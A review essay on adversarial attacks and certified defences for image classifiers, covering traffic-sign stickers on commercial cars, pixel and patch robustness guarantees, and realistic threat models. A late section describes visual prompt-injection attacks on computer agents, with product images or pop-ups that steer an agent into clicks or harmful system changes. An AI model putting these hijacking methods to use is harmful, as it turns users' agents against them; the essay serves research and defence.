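In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether stickers could hide a stop sign or a 25 mph sign from complete commercial systems. They drove four borrowed or rented cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years at 5 mph towards signs on the roof of a car park. They reproduced three published attacks, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, and computed each on two publicly available detectors because the cars' own networks are secret.

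Not every car recognises both signs, so there were 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and source detector. The researchers tested each combination three times. Two worked every time and the other 28 never did, an overall success rate of 6.7%. In the original papers, the same attacks had worked on academic models not used to create them 51.6% of the time on average.

Both successes involved the stop sign and the same car. One was the attack by Eykholt and colleagues, which had transferred between academic models in only 18.9% of cases. The attack with the best published transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars, although its designers had reported fooling a commercial vehicle. Results on academic models therefore gave little indication of which cars an attack would fool.

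The low overall rate can't be attributed to the camera alone, because these attacks also had to transfer to an unknown network, which defeats many patches even in digital tests. Wang and colleagues propose a further cause, which is that cars keep a detected sign in memory. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it, and drove past the spot up to a minute later. Three of the four cars responded every time as if the sign were still there.

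A car with this kind of memory needs to recognise the sign only once. Suppose it has 20 chances as it approaches, and a sticker hides the sign with a probability of 95% each time. If the chances were independent, the sticker would hide the sign all 20 times with a probability of 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Successive views resemble each other, so the real figure would probably be higher. Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that is not there. Again assuming independence, a 5% chance of success at each of 20 moments gives a 64% chance of at least one false detection.

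When Wang and colleagues accounted for memory, the success rates of some earlier hiding attacks fell from 50–90% to at most 6.6%, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the network. But memory does not explain all the attacks' failures on the road. The one car without it resisted every attack, and the car that two attacks fooled had it.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs consistently fooled one car's commercial system in real driving. Some attacks in the later test also worked every time on one car, so the two results are compatible. But the later test gives good reason to doubt that a sign which fools one model of car will fool another.

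## Does a defence against patches protect against scattered pixels?

A patch leaves large connected pieces of the image unchanged, such as whole columns, and a classifier may still recognise the object from one of these pieces. The same number of scattered pixels can alter every such piece. Most certified defences against patches depend on the unchanged pieces, so they guarantee little or nothing against scattered pixels. A guarantee against scattered pixels also covers patches that fit within its pixel budget, but those budgets have been small.

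Early defences came without guarantees. Local gradient smoothing tones down places where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, as they often do in a patch. Digital watermarking hides dense regions that strongly affect the prediction. According to He and colleagues, who designed the DorPatch attack, attackers got past local gradient smoothing by including the smoothing in their own optimisation. They got past digital watermarking by replacing the hiding step, which has no useful gradient, with an approximation that has one. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) reports that one attack cut the accuracy of local gradient smoothing on ImageNet to 14%.

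To defend against scattered pixels, Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas proposed in 2018 to reconstruct the original picture with a sparse Fourier transform. The method assumes that a few wave patterns describe most of a natural picture and that a handful of altered pixels do not fit them. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) list this among the practical defences. They argue that resisting existing attacks does not prove a defence secure, so they set out to provide a proof.

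### Voting on a few random pixels

Their 2019 defence, randomized ablation, works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the image, keep r randomly chosen pixels in each and blank out the rest.
2. Classify every copy with a network trained on such copies.
3. Output the class with the most votes.

The network has to distinguish a blank pixel from a black one, so Levine and Feizi give each pixel six values instead of three: red, green, blue, and 1 minus each of them. The six values of a real colour add up to 3, while those of a blank pixel are all 0. A contemporary method by Lee and colleagues filled the gaps with random colours, without marking which pixels were real. For the median ImageNet image, that method guaranteed protection against a change to one colour value, compared with 16 whole pixels for ablation.

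The guarantee rests on the copies that contain none of the changed pixels. These copies look the same with and without the attack, so the network votes the same way on them. If the image has d pixels and the attacker changes k, the share of possible copies with at least one changed pixel is

Δ = 1 − C(d − k, r) / C(d, r),

where C(d, r) is the number of ways to choose r pixels out of d. At worst, the attacker turns all the votes in this share against the winning class. A class that started with a share p of the votes therefore keeps at least p − Δ, and the prediction cannot change if

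p − Δ > 0.5.

This holds for any positions and colours, even if the attacker knows everything about the network. There are too many possible copies to classify, so Levine and Feizi estimate p from 10,000 random ones, and each certificate holds with 95% confidence.

A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels. If the attacker changes 25 of them and each copy keeps 75, the share of copies that contain a changed pixel, Δ, is about 85%. Even a unanimous vote could then fall to 15%, so no image can be certified. To bring Δ below one half, the defender may keep at most 27 pixels per copy, less than 3% of the image. If each copy keeps 25 pixels, Δ is 46.5%, and the winning class needs more than 96.5% of the votes. With this setting, the classifier labelled 68.3% of clean images correctly, and Levine and Feizi could certify 13.3%.

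The defence could guarantee more images against smaller changes. With the best settings, it guaranteed the median test image against changes to 7 pixels on CIFAR-10, 8 on MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits) and 16 on ImageNet. These medians count an image that the classifier got wrong as a failure. But the defence lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the classifier got 78% of clean images right with 75 pixels per copy, compared with 93% for the same kind of network without the defence. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 76% to 61%.

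The certificates may be too cautious. A black-box attack had to change 31 pixels to fool the MNIST classifier on the median image, while the certificate guaranteed robustness to only 8. A better attack might need fewer than 31, so the true minimum lies somewhere between the two. The same attack needed 9 pixels against an undefended network.

### Showing one strip at a time

Levine and Feizi adapted the defence to patches by changing which pixels each copy keeps. Each copy shows one vertical strip, s columns wide, instead of random pixels, and the rest is blank. A strip that runs over the right edge continues at the left, so a CIFAR-10 image has 32 possible strips, one starting at each column. A patch m pixels wide overlaps m + s − 1 of them. For example, a 5 by 5 patch overlaps 8 of the 32 strips, or 25%, when the strips are 4 columns wide.

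The network votes on every strip. If n_c is the number of votes for class c, the prediction c cannot change as long as, for every other class c′,

n_c ≥ n_c′ + 2(m + s − 1),

with one extra vote required if a tie would go to c′. The factor of 2 is there because the attacker may take 8 votes away from c and give all of them to c′. If 24 strips vote for the correct class and 8 for one rival, the worst attack produces a tie at 16, so 75% agreement is enough when the tie goes to the correct class. If the other votes are divided among several classes, or the network abstains on some strips, the correct class can do with fewer. For example, 20 votes are enough if no rival has more than 4.

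The table compares the two methods for a 5 by 5 patch on CIFAR-10.

| What each copy shows | Visible pixels | Copies the patch can affect | Agreement needed | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 75 | 85% | impossible | 78.3% | 0% |
| Random pixels | 25 | 46.5% | more than 96.5% | 68.3% | 13.3% |
| One strip of width 4 | 128 | 25% | about 75% | 83.8% | 57.6% |

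Each strip contains five times as many pixels as the random selection of 25, yet the patch affects a smaller share of the copies. If each copy showed 128 random pixels instead, the patch would affect about 97% of them. Random ablation doesn't benefit when the changed pixels are close together, because a random selection is equally likely to include any pixel.

Strips also make the certificate exact, because a defender can classify all 32 of them, whereas random ablation relies on a sample of thousands of copies. On CIFAR-10, removing the random sampling alone raised certified accuracy by about 7 percentage points.

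Square blocks work almost as well as strips. A 5 by 5 patch overlaps (5 + 12 − 1)² = 256 of the 1,024 possible 12 by 12 blocks, which is again 25%. On the images that Levine and Feizi used to choose their settings, these blocks gave a certified accuracy of 55.7%, compared with 58.1% for strips of width 4. The difference was larger on MNIST.

An earlier certified defence by Chiang and colleagues bounds how much a patch can change the values in each layer of the network. On CIFAR-10, it reached a certified accuracy of 30.3% and classified only 47.8% of clean images correctly. On ImageNet, strips of width 25 gave a certified accuracy of 13.9% against patches of 42 by 42 pixels.

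Later work improved on these 2020 figures. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) combined the strips with transformers, which can leave out the tokens of blank tiles. According to *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023), the combination raised certified accuracy and cut computing time without much loss of ordinary accuracy.

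### Five scattered pixels against the strips

The strip defence gives no certificate against five scattered pixels. One changed pixel lies in four strips of width 4, so five pixels placed at least four columns apart affect 20 strips. The correct class would need a lead of 40 votes, but there are only 32 strips. Eight pixels, one in every fourth column, affect every strip.

The same defence can in principle certify an image against a 13-by-13 patch, which covers 169 pixels and affects 16 strips, if the vote is unanimous and a tie goes to the correct class. The defence therefore depends far more on the shape of the change than on the number of pixels.

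Even without a certificate, five pixels may fail to fool the classifier, because an attacker would also have to find colours that change enough votes. Levine and Feizi did not report an attack with scattered pixels on the strip defence. They tried faint changes to every pixel, which also reach every strip, and the defended classifier did somewhat worse than an undefended one.

### Covering the patch with a mask

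Other certified defences try to remove the patch's influence by masking it. PatchGuard, by Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, uses a network that examines the image through many small windows and combines the results. A patch can change only the results from windows it overlaps, and PatchGuard masks a region of results with suspiciously strong evidence for one class.

Suppose a 32 by 32 image is divided into overlapping windows of 9 by 9 pixels, one for each of the 24² = 576 possible positions. A 5 by 5 patch can overlap at most 13² = 169 of them, or 29%. Nine scattered pixels in a three by three grid, spaced nine pixels apart, can overlap all 576, so masking only some of the windows' results would not remove every change.

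*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* describes PatchGuard's guarantee as higher than that of the strip defence but brittle, because it disappears if the patch is even slightly larger than the defender planned for. With strips, the required agreement between votes rises gradually as the patch grows. A 9 by 9 patch affects 12 of 32 strips, so 28 votes against 4 are enough, again if a tie goes to the correct class. PatchGuard's small windows are a further limitation, since standard networks such as ResNet combine information from much larger areas.

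PatchCleanser works with any classifier. It assumes that a mask of known size can cover the whole patch, and it tries enough mask positions that at least one does. The classifier first labels a copy of the image with the mask at each position. If all the labels agree, PatchCleanser outputs that label. If they disagree, it adds a second mask to the masked copies and looks for a copy whose label stays the same wherever the second mask is placed.

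The proof requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. Now add a patch:

- One of the first masks hides the patch completely. The classifier then gives the correct label, and continues to give it under every second mask.
- Another first mask may leave part of the patch visible and produce a wrong label. One of the second masks will hide the patch and bring back the correct label, so the wrong label cannot be unanimous.

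Only the correct label can pass. A defender using 36 mask positions must check 36 single masks and 630 pairs to issue a certificate.

The defender must choose a mask large enough to cover the patch but small enough to leave the object recognisable. Scattered pixels make this impossible, because a mask that covers two changed pixels in opposite corners must cover the whole picture. The proof therefore fails against an attacker who can change only two pixels, although the classifier might still label the image correctly.

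### A certificate for the wrong label

PatchCleanser can resist an attack that breaks its assumption. It did so when He and colleagues tried the sticker attack by Eykholt's group, whose separate stickers need not fit under a single mask. Apparently, hiding some of the stickers with a mask was enough to stop the attack from working.

Then He and colleagues designed DorPatch to keep working when partly hidden. It spreads its pieces widely across the picture and uses a step called image dropout to make the pattern withstand masks in different places. The attacker has full access to the classifier but knows nothing about the defence.

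If the wrong label survives every pair of masks, PatchCleanser outputs and certifies it. A false certificate is worse than an ordinary error because the user has been told to trust the prediction. If an image meets the proof's requirement, a single patch that fits under the mask can't cause a false certificate, because one of the masks would hide the patch and the classifier would return the correct label. DorPatch spreads its changes out, so it doesn't contradict the proof, but the defence is unreliable for anyone who can't rule out such an attack.

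He and colleagues conclude that attacks like theirs can evade any certified defence that assumes a patch of bounded size. Their conclusion is convincing for defences that use masks, because a mask large enough to hide most of a widely spread pattern would also hide the object. Random ablation doesn't rely on that assumption, so its certificates also cover spread-out changes, but only up to a limited number of pixels, which is 16 for the median ImageNet image.

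### Training on scattered pixels or on patches

Adversarial training gives no proof of robustness, but it can protect more images in practice. The strongest scattered-pixel defence that Zhong and Liu tested, sTRADES, alters each training image with 20 steps of their Sparse-PGD attack. It trains the network to label the clean image correctly and to give similar predictions on the clean and altered versions. On CIFAR-10, with 20 changed pixels, the network's measured robust accuracy was 61.7%, compared with 0.0% for an undefended network. Its accuracy on clean images was 89.8%, about four points below the undefended network's.

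A simpler version of the training also worked on larger images of traffic signs. With 600 changed pixels, 1.2% of the image, the trained network kept 85.4% accuracy, while the undefended one kept 0.3%. Training against other kinds of change helped much less. On CIFAR-10, with 20 changed pixels, networks trained against faint changes to every pixel kept 5% to 7% accuracy, those trained against L2 changes kept 5% to 14%, and those trained against L1 changes kept about 17%.

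*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* raised accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 65.5% in 2025, mainly by adding random noise and training with softer labels, which spread some probability over several classes. Accuracy on clean images fell to 82.2%. A faster version, which takes one attack step per training image, reached 63.0% in 50 minutes of training instead of more than five hours.

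Earlier one-step training did much worse, reaching only 31.0% with sTRADES. With the simpler method, the network kept 90.4% accuracy against the one-step attack but 0.0% against Sparse-AutoAttack. When the researchers varied the strength of the one-step changes but kept their positions the same, most of the images still did not fool the network. They concluded that the one-step attack had been choosing poor positions. A defender who trains on scattered pixels therefore has to search for effective positions in every training image, just as an attacker would.

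A defender training on patches has far fewer positions to search. Rao and colleagues trained networks on patches from their LOAP attack, which optimises the position along with the colours. If the patch always appeared in one corner, the network could learn to ignore that corner. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik similarly trained networks on rectangular occlusions. Their attack first finds the position where a plain grey rectangle does the most damage, then optimises the colours inside it. Both methods still need a lot of computation because they generate attacks throughout training.

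In Zhong and Liu's cross-tests, training on scattered pixels gave some protection against patches, but less than training on patches did. Against a 5 by 5 patch on CIFAR-10, it raised robust accuracy slightly less than half as much (to 26.7%, compared with 55.9%). Against two 10 by 10 patches on ImageNet-100, the gain was only about a fifth as large.

This result is more surprising because Zhong and Liu trained their CIFAR-10 networks with up to 120 scattered pixels, more than they allowed in the tests. Training therefore permitted every 5 by 5 and every 10 by 10 patch. The network was still vulnerable to patches, most likely because Sparse-PGD rarely arranged its pixels in a block. Adversarial training protects against the attacks that the search finds, which may be a small part of what the constraint permits.

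Zhong and Liu did not report the opposite test, with scattered pixels against a network trained on patches. But an attacker who can change any 25 pixels can choose a 5 by 5 patch, so the patch-trained network's true robust accuracy against 25 scattered pixels is at most 55.9%, the patch result. It could be far lower, because the network was not trained on isolated changes.

### Which patches a pixel guarantee covers

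A certificate against k scattered pixels covers every permitted change to at most k pixels, wherever those pixels are. This includes every s by s patch with s² ≤ k, and any frame or collection of groups with at most k pixels in total. The 13.3% of CIFAR-10 images that Levine and Feizi certified against 25 scattered pixels are therefore also safe from every 5 by 5 patch, with the same 95% confidence. Their patch certificates, which cover 57.6% of the images, give no corresponding guarantee against scattered pixels.

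A measured robust accuracy does not carry over in this way, because the attack used to measure it may have missed some images that fool the network. For example, the sTRADES network did worse against two small patches than against scattered pixels, although the patches covered slightly fewer pixels in total.

A guarantee against scattered pixels extends only to patches that fit within its pixel budget. A guarantee for 20 pixels covers a 4 by 4 patch, which has 16 pixels, but not a 5 by 5 patch, which has 25. A classifier could resist every change to 20 pixels and still fail on every image with a 20 by 20 patch, which changes 400. Expressing the budget as a percentage can obscure how many pixels it covers, since 20 pixels are 2% of a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.04% of a 224 by 224 image.

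Raising the guarantee to 400 scattered pixels would be very difficult with random ablation. The guarantee requires that fewer than half of the copies contain a changed pixel, so each copy of a 224 by 224 image could keep at most 86 of its 50,176 pixels. Even with 500 pixels per copy, Levine and Feizi's ImageNet classifier got only 53% of clean images right. The task is much easier if the defender can assume that the 400 pixels form a single 20 by 20 patch. The patch overlaps 44 of the 224 strips of width 25, so a vote of 156 to 68 is enough if a tie goes to the correct class.

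## Which constraint describes real attackers?

A constraint describes an attacker well if it permits the changes that person could make and no others. Most of the experiments so far started from a constraint without clearly defining the attacker. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued that security research should instead start by asking who would want to fool each system, what that person could change, and whether an easier method would achieve the same goal.

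In the standard test, the attacker has to alter a random test image, but many real attackers can choose the picture. If any wrong answer will do, they can submit ordinary photographs, without changing any pixels, until the classifier makes a mistake. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, and it works against every classifier that makes errors.

### What each attacker can touch

| Attacker | Pixels within reach | Main limits | Closest constraint |
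|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads a picture | All | The picture must still serve its purpose | None |
| Uploads a video with a border | All | Viewers must still want to watch | Frame, by choice |
| Puts stickers or objects in a scene | Those showing surfaces within reach | Camera, cost, being noticed | One or several patches |
| Supplies an advert or product picture | One region of a page | Page layout, the site's own checks | Patch in a fixed position |
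| Owns the whole web page | All of the page | The page must look plausible | None |
| Puts something on the lens | Broad, blurred areas | Optics | None |
| Disturbs the sensor | Single elements, rows or larger areas | Little choice of colours | Scattered pixels or groups, roughly |

Someone who uploads a picture can change any pixel in it, so the only limit is that the picture must still serve its purpose. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a harasser who wants to get compromising images of a particular person past a social network's filter. The person has to stay recognisable. A spammer who puts an advert into an image has even more freedom, because the whole image can be made from scratch, with no original against which to count changed pixels.

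Video pirates face a similar limit. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match needs to get past software that compares streams with the original, but viewers will tolerate obvious changes as long as they can follow the fight. Żołna and colleagues proposed the frame for this kind of uploader. A pirate can also crop the picture or change all of it, so the frame describes one method of attack rather than the limit of the pirate's access.

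A fixed pixel budget can't describe an attacker who puts a sticker on a sign, because the number of pixels the sticker covers changes with distance. In the earlier example, the same 10 cm sticker covered 400 pixels at one distance and 100 at twice that distance. A limit on the sticker's area, either in square centimetres or as a share of the object's surface, would describe this attacker better.

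Lens attacks fit none of the constraints, because their marks are translucent and spread over thousands of pixels. Sensor faults come closest to scattered pixels, but a fault in the circuit that reads out one row would alter the whole row, so the altered pixels would form a group.

### Why would an attacker stop at 50 pixels?

The main objection to the L0 constraint, which follows from the first row of the table, is that an attacker who can rewrite 50 chosen pixels of an image file can usually rewrite the other 50,126 as well. Software changes them all as easily as it changes one, so an attacker whose 50 pixels fail has no reason to stop at 50. The same objection applies to an attacker inside the system with access to the exact numbers that enter the network, who could probably replace the whole picture or change the label that comes out.

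Gilmer and colleagues showed how much an attacker gains by ignoring such limits. They took a handwritten-digit classifier that was the best available at resisting faint changes, and let the attack rewrite the background of each picture, defined as every pixel more than two steps from a bright stroke. The digit itself stayed intact, but the classifier got every altered picture wrong. In a second test, they drew a line in a random direction across each digit. This required no knowledge of the network, and half the time it caused an error within about six attempts.

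Papernot's and Su's groups also defended a pixel budget as a limit on what a viewer might notice, but the number of changed pixels is a poor measure of visibility. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel changes nearly every pixel, yet hardly anyone would notice, while fifty white dots on a dark sky would stand out at once.

An L0 limit makes more sense where each change has a downside for the attacker. Gilmer and colleagues exempt an earlier study of spam filters from their criticism because it gave a realistic reason for limiting the number of changes. A spammer presumably loses some readers with each word they disguise. Someone editing an image file loses nothing comparable by changing one more pixel.

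The objection has three replies, which succeed to different degrees. One is that a defender may not know whether an attacker will use a square, a scratch or several small stickers, and a guarantee against scattered pixels covers all of these as long as they change no more pixels than its budget allows. On this view, defending against the L0 attacker is useful even though no such attacker exists.

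This works only when robustness has been proven, and current guarantees cover too few pixels for many real stickers. When researchers have only measured robustness, a defence can appear to do better against a strictly more powerful attacker. Gilmer and colleagues call this hardness inversion and treat it as a sign that the evaluation was incomplete. For example, some of Zhong and Liu's networks resisted scattered pixels better than patches of the same total size.

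A second reply is that scattered pixels represent faulty or disturbed sensors, but faults hit the most damaging positions only by chance. Suppose that altering 50 random pixels misleads a classifier once in a million cases. Faulty cameras would then cause almost no extra errors, while an attacker who searched for the right 50 pixels might succeed on nearly every picture. Robust accuracy under a scattered attack is therefore a poor measure of how well a classifier handles ordinary faults, which should be tested by altering pixels at random.

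A dead sensor element also records the same dark value whatever an attacker would prefer, so a fault model should restrict the colours. Gilmer and colleagues cite work by Globerson and Roweis that is closer to this case. It covers classifiers that have to cope with randomly deleted pixels, and also includes guarantees for the worst choice of deletions. An attacker who could disable chosen elements would be a real L0 attacker with very few colours available, but in most systems resizing would then dilute each fault.

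The third reply is to give up the claim about security. Scattered attacks can help researchers study how a network works, as Papernot's and Su's groups wanted to, even if nobody would ever carry one out. If changing five pixels turns a correct label into a wrong one, the network depends on details that a person would ignore. Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, adds a note that research on small changes is useful basic science when it reveals shortcomings of neural networks. Gilmer's group asks researchers to either study a realistic attacker or give a reason unrelated to security.

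This last reply is the most convincing for images. It supports using scattered pixels as a probe, but it doesn't give an engineer a reason to accept lower accuracy on ordinary photographs in exchange for resistance to scattered-pixel attacks.

### One square block as a stand-in for stickers

The case for patches starts from existing physical attacks. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, observe that adversarial eyeglasses and stickers on stop signs both cover part of what the camera sees. They argue that the attacker's need to avoid suspicion limits the size of the covered area but not necessarily its shape or position. They therefore let the attacker place one rectangle of fixed size anywhere in the image and fill it with almost any colours. They describe this as close to an L0 attack with the added requirement that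 the pixels touch, which reflects common physical limits.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the rectangle is a simplification. Glasses are not rectangular, and an attacker usually can't put a sticker at an arbitrary point in a scene. Their simulated attacks also ignore printing and changes of viewpoint, which makes the simulated attacker stronger than a real one, the safer error for a defender to make.

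The single block is too restrictive when the attacker uses several pieces. Eykholt's group used separate stickers, and the many pieces used by He and colleagues fooled a classifier every time when captured by a camera. A rectangle that covered all of the pieces would cover most of the object. Giulivi and colleagues still call an attack deployable only if it stays within one small connected region, because they consider it hardly feasible to place separate regions accurately on a target. The physical trials suggest that this rule is too strict, and their own best attack violates it with three separate scratches.

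Their other condition, that every changed pixel must lie on the target object, is more useful. It rules out most frames, since the edge of a photograph usually shows the background. A border printed on a poster forms a frame only if the photograph ends at the poster's edge. Giulivi and colleagues also point out that someone could draw a scratch with a marker or a spray can, whereas a patch needs a printed sticker, so the best shape for a real attacker may depend on the tools available.

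Training a classifier against one patch shape may also protect it against others. In one test by Wu and colleagues, training on 7 by 7 squares kept accuracy above 90% against simulated copies of the separate stop-sign stickers. But the test used only 40 stop signs, and training on 10 by 5 rectangles worked significantly less well. A proof that relies on a mask doesn't extend to shapes the mask fails to cover.

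How suspicious a patch looks depends on its content as well as its size. Wu and colleagues note that people would take a few stickers for vandalism but would find a printed poster over the whole sign highly suspicious. A small square of bright noise may attract more attention than a larger patch of ordinary graffiti. The patch constraint allows any colours, so it includes many patches that an attacker worried about witnesses would never use.

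Whether witnesses matter depends on the system. Gilmer and colleagues consider an intruder who must pass as a particular employee at a door with both a face recognition camera and a guard. Adversarial glasses would fool only the camera, so a good prosthetic disguise would work better. If nobody watches the door, the intruder can hold anything up to the camera, so a patch doesn't need to be small or inconspicuous.

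The simplest alternative to a patch is to hide the object. To make cars miss a stop sign, an attacker can put a bag over it, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it down. These methods need no knowledge of the classifier, and they work in any light and from any angle. A driver who wants to avoid tickets from traffic cameras can likewise hide the license plate with simulated mud, a retractable cover or a spray sold to overexpose photographs of it. Making the plate unreadable also defeats human reviewers, who might catch a misreading by the classifier.

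Gilmer and colleagues conclude that designers of self-driving cars have to prepare for missing signs anyway, since signs fall over in the wind. This weakens the case for treating stickers as a separate danger to traffic, but not the case for studying patches in general. An inconspicuous change can stay in place longer than a bag over the sign and is easier to deny. A patch can also work from beside an object that the attacker cannot touch, as the printed "toaster" patch did. The patch constraint is most realistic when the attacker can reach only one small area.

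### Rented space on a screen

Computer agents have made this kind of attacker possible. An agent takes a screenshot, passes it to a vision-language model, and carries out the action the model outputs, such as a click or a keystroke. Anyone who can put a picture on the screen controls part of the model's input. *SnapGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting such attacks, distinguishes a seller who uploads a manipulated product picture to a shopping site from a website owner who controls everything on the page.

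The seller's access matches a patch better than any of the physical examples do. Suppose the site shows product pictures at 300 by 300 pixels on a screen of 1,920 by 1,080. The seller controls 90,000 pixels, or 4.3% of the screenshot, and changing all of them is no harder than changing one. An L0 constraint with k = 90,000 would also allow changes to the site's own buttons and the browser's address bar. The region constraint excludes those changes, which the seller has no way to make.

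Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, define the seller's options in almost these terms. If R is the region that the attacker controls, they allow

Δ = {δ : δ = 0 outside R, and every value of δ is a whole number from −ε to ε}.

The colour values are whole numbers so that the result is a valid screenshot with 8 bits per colour. The limit ε keeps the change too faint for a person to notice, but it also makes the attack weaker than a patch with unrestricted colours. The site does not impose this limit, so an attacker who expected no human viewer could drop it.

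The position of R normally depends on the page layout, so the attacker only has to choose the colours, as with a frame. The agent's other software adds conditions that an attack on a classifier doesn't have to meet. Before the model receives the screenshot, a program draws numbered boxes around buttons and text. Aichberger and colleagues require that no box overlaps R and that their changes don't alter the program's output. They also have to allow for resizing, because the attacker alters the original screen but the model receives a smaller copy.

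They report that one image can work with instructions and screen layouts not used to compute it. A social media post, an advert, a PDF or a desktop wallpaper could carry the image. If a hijacked agent shared the post, the attack could spread to other users.

Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, apply the same idea to an advertiser who can replace one picture on an otherwise trustworthy page. A typical goal is to make the agent's next action "Click the Add to Cart button". The attack first uses an image generator to make a natural-looking picture that pushes the model towards this action. It then adds further changes to the darkest 30% of pixels in the region, where a viewer is less likely to see them. It measures brightness as

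0.299 R + 0.587 G + 0.114 B,

where R, G and B are the pixel's three colour values. A pure blue pixel scores 0.114 and a pure green one 0.587, so the attack treats blue as much darker.

Neither of the basic constraints describes these extra changes, which are scattered within a patch. Their number doesn't matter in itself. Dai and colleagues limit them to dark pixels to keep the picture plausible, and the advertiser's need to pass a site's review could justify that choice. This need is a better reason for sparsity than a fixed budget of 50 pixels, because it follows from what the attacker wants to hide and from whom.

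Although the access is realistic, these studies assume that the attacker knows a great deal. Aichberger and colleagues need the model's weights to compute gradients. Dai and colleagues also assume access to the weights, and argue that many users will run openly available models to save money. *AgentHijack* (2026) trains each patch on the same model it attacks, and shows it at a fixed place on a web page that the researchers control. It counts an attack as successful only if the computer ends up in a harmful state, such as a stopped service or a changed configuration file. An attacker who does not know which model a visitor's agent uses would have to rely on transfer, which often fails between unrelated networks.

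Like someone who uploads a picture, someone who owns the whole page faces no localized constraint. For this attacker, researchers developed WebInject, which computes faint changes to an entire page. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) contrasts this earlier attack with others that alter only one picture. A page owner can also use plain words. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests agents with a pop-up that greets the user, asks them to sign in and offers a large "Continue" button that links to a malicious program. A few lines of HTML produce the pop-up, without gradients or a pixel budget. An advertiser could also try readable instructions, although a site's reviewers would be more likely to spot them.

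### What attackers have been caught doing

The attacks on agents described above, like the printed stickers and glasses, were all demonstrations by researchers rather than attacks by people with something to gain. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples.

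Apruzzese and colleagues then asked a security company for data from a working detector of phishing pages, which imitate well-known websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector was unsure about roughly 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. They examined a small sample of the rest and found tricks that had been known for decades.

A larger study supports the same conclusion. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, tested seven detectors on 451,514 real phishing pages collected between July 2021 and July 2023, and examined 6,000 failures by hand. One page replaced the "facebook" logo with "FACEBOOK" in another font. Others changed a logo's colours or left it out, which left detectors that identify brands by their logos with nothing to compare.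 Some removed the login form, which defeats detectors that look for one. The study also includes computed perturbations of logos, but the researchers made those themselves.

An attacker who changes a logo built the entire page and can rearrange any of it, as long as the page still convinces the victim. The patch constraint therefore misdescribes this attacker, even though the logo occupies one block of the screen. The other attacks that Gilmer and colleagues report from real use have equally loose limits, and none of the attackers seems to have restricted how many pixels they changed. Pirates crop videos or film a television screen, and a news report that Gilmer and colleagues cite describes films hidden inside 360-degree videos. Spammers design image adverts to get past filters.

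The queries and feedback that a random search needs are a likely reason. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past an unknown detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-place team 608, and both relied only on their own expertise. Sparse-RS can need fewer queries than that for one easy photograph, but it needs the classifier's exact scores after every attempt. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as having several layers, the first of which try to block attacks that depend on many queries. The result depends on several of the layers and is delayed, so a random search would get little feedback to guide it.

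Few academic studies account for the money and effort involved. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences for machine learning that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none measured the human effort. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, also note that researchers often study a model in isolation, although in practice it is part of a larger system.

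Apruzzese and colleagues say that security practitioners have not made defences against adversarial examples a priority because actual attackers use simple tactics. The evidence supports this for phishing and spam, but it does not rule out that some attackers compute gradients. The 9,000 phishing pages were ones the detector had classified with low confidence. A fully successful attack would have led the detector to classify the page as harmless with high confidence, so the page would not have been in the sample. Ji and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from reported phishing addresses, but a person who inspects a screenshot may not see a faint perturbation. An incident database can also miss attacks, since victims may not know why a classifier failed and attackers have little reason to tell them.

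Apruzzese and colleagues ended their February 2023 presentation by asking whether real attackers compute gradients, and answered that they could not prove it yet. That was two years before Aichberger and colleagues published their attack on computer agents. We also can't infer much from phishing pages about what an advertiser would do because, unlike an advertiser, a phisher can redesign the whole page.
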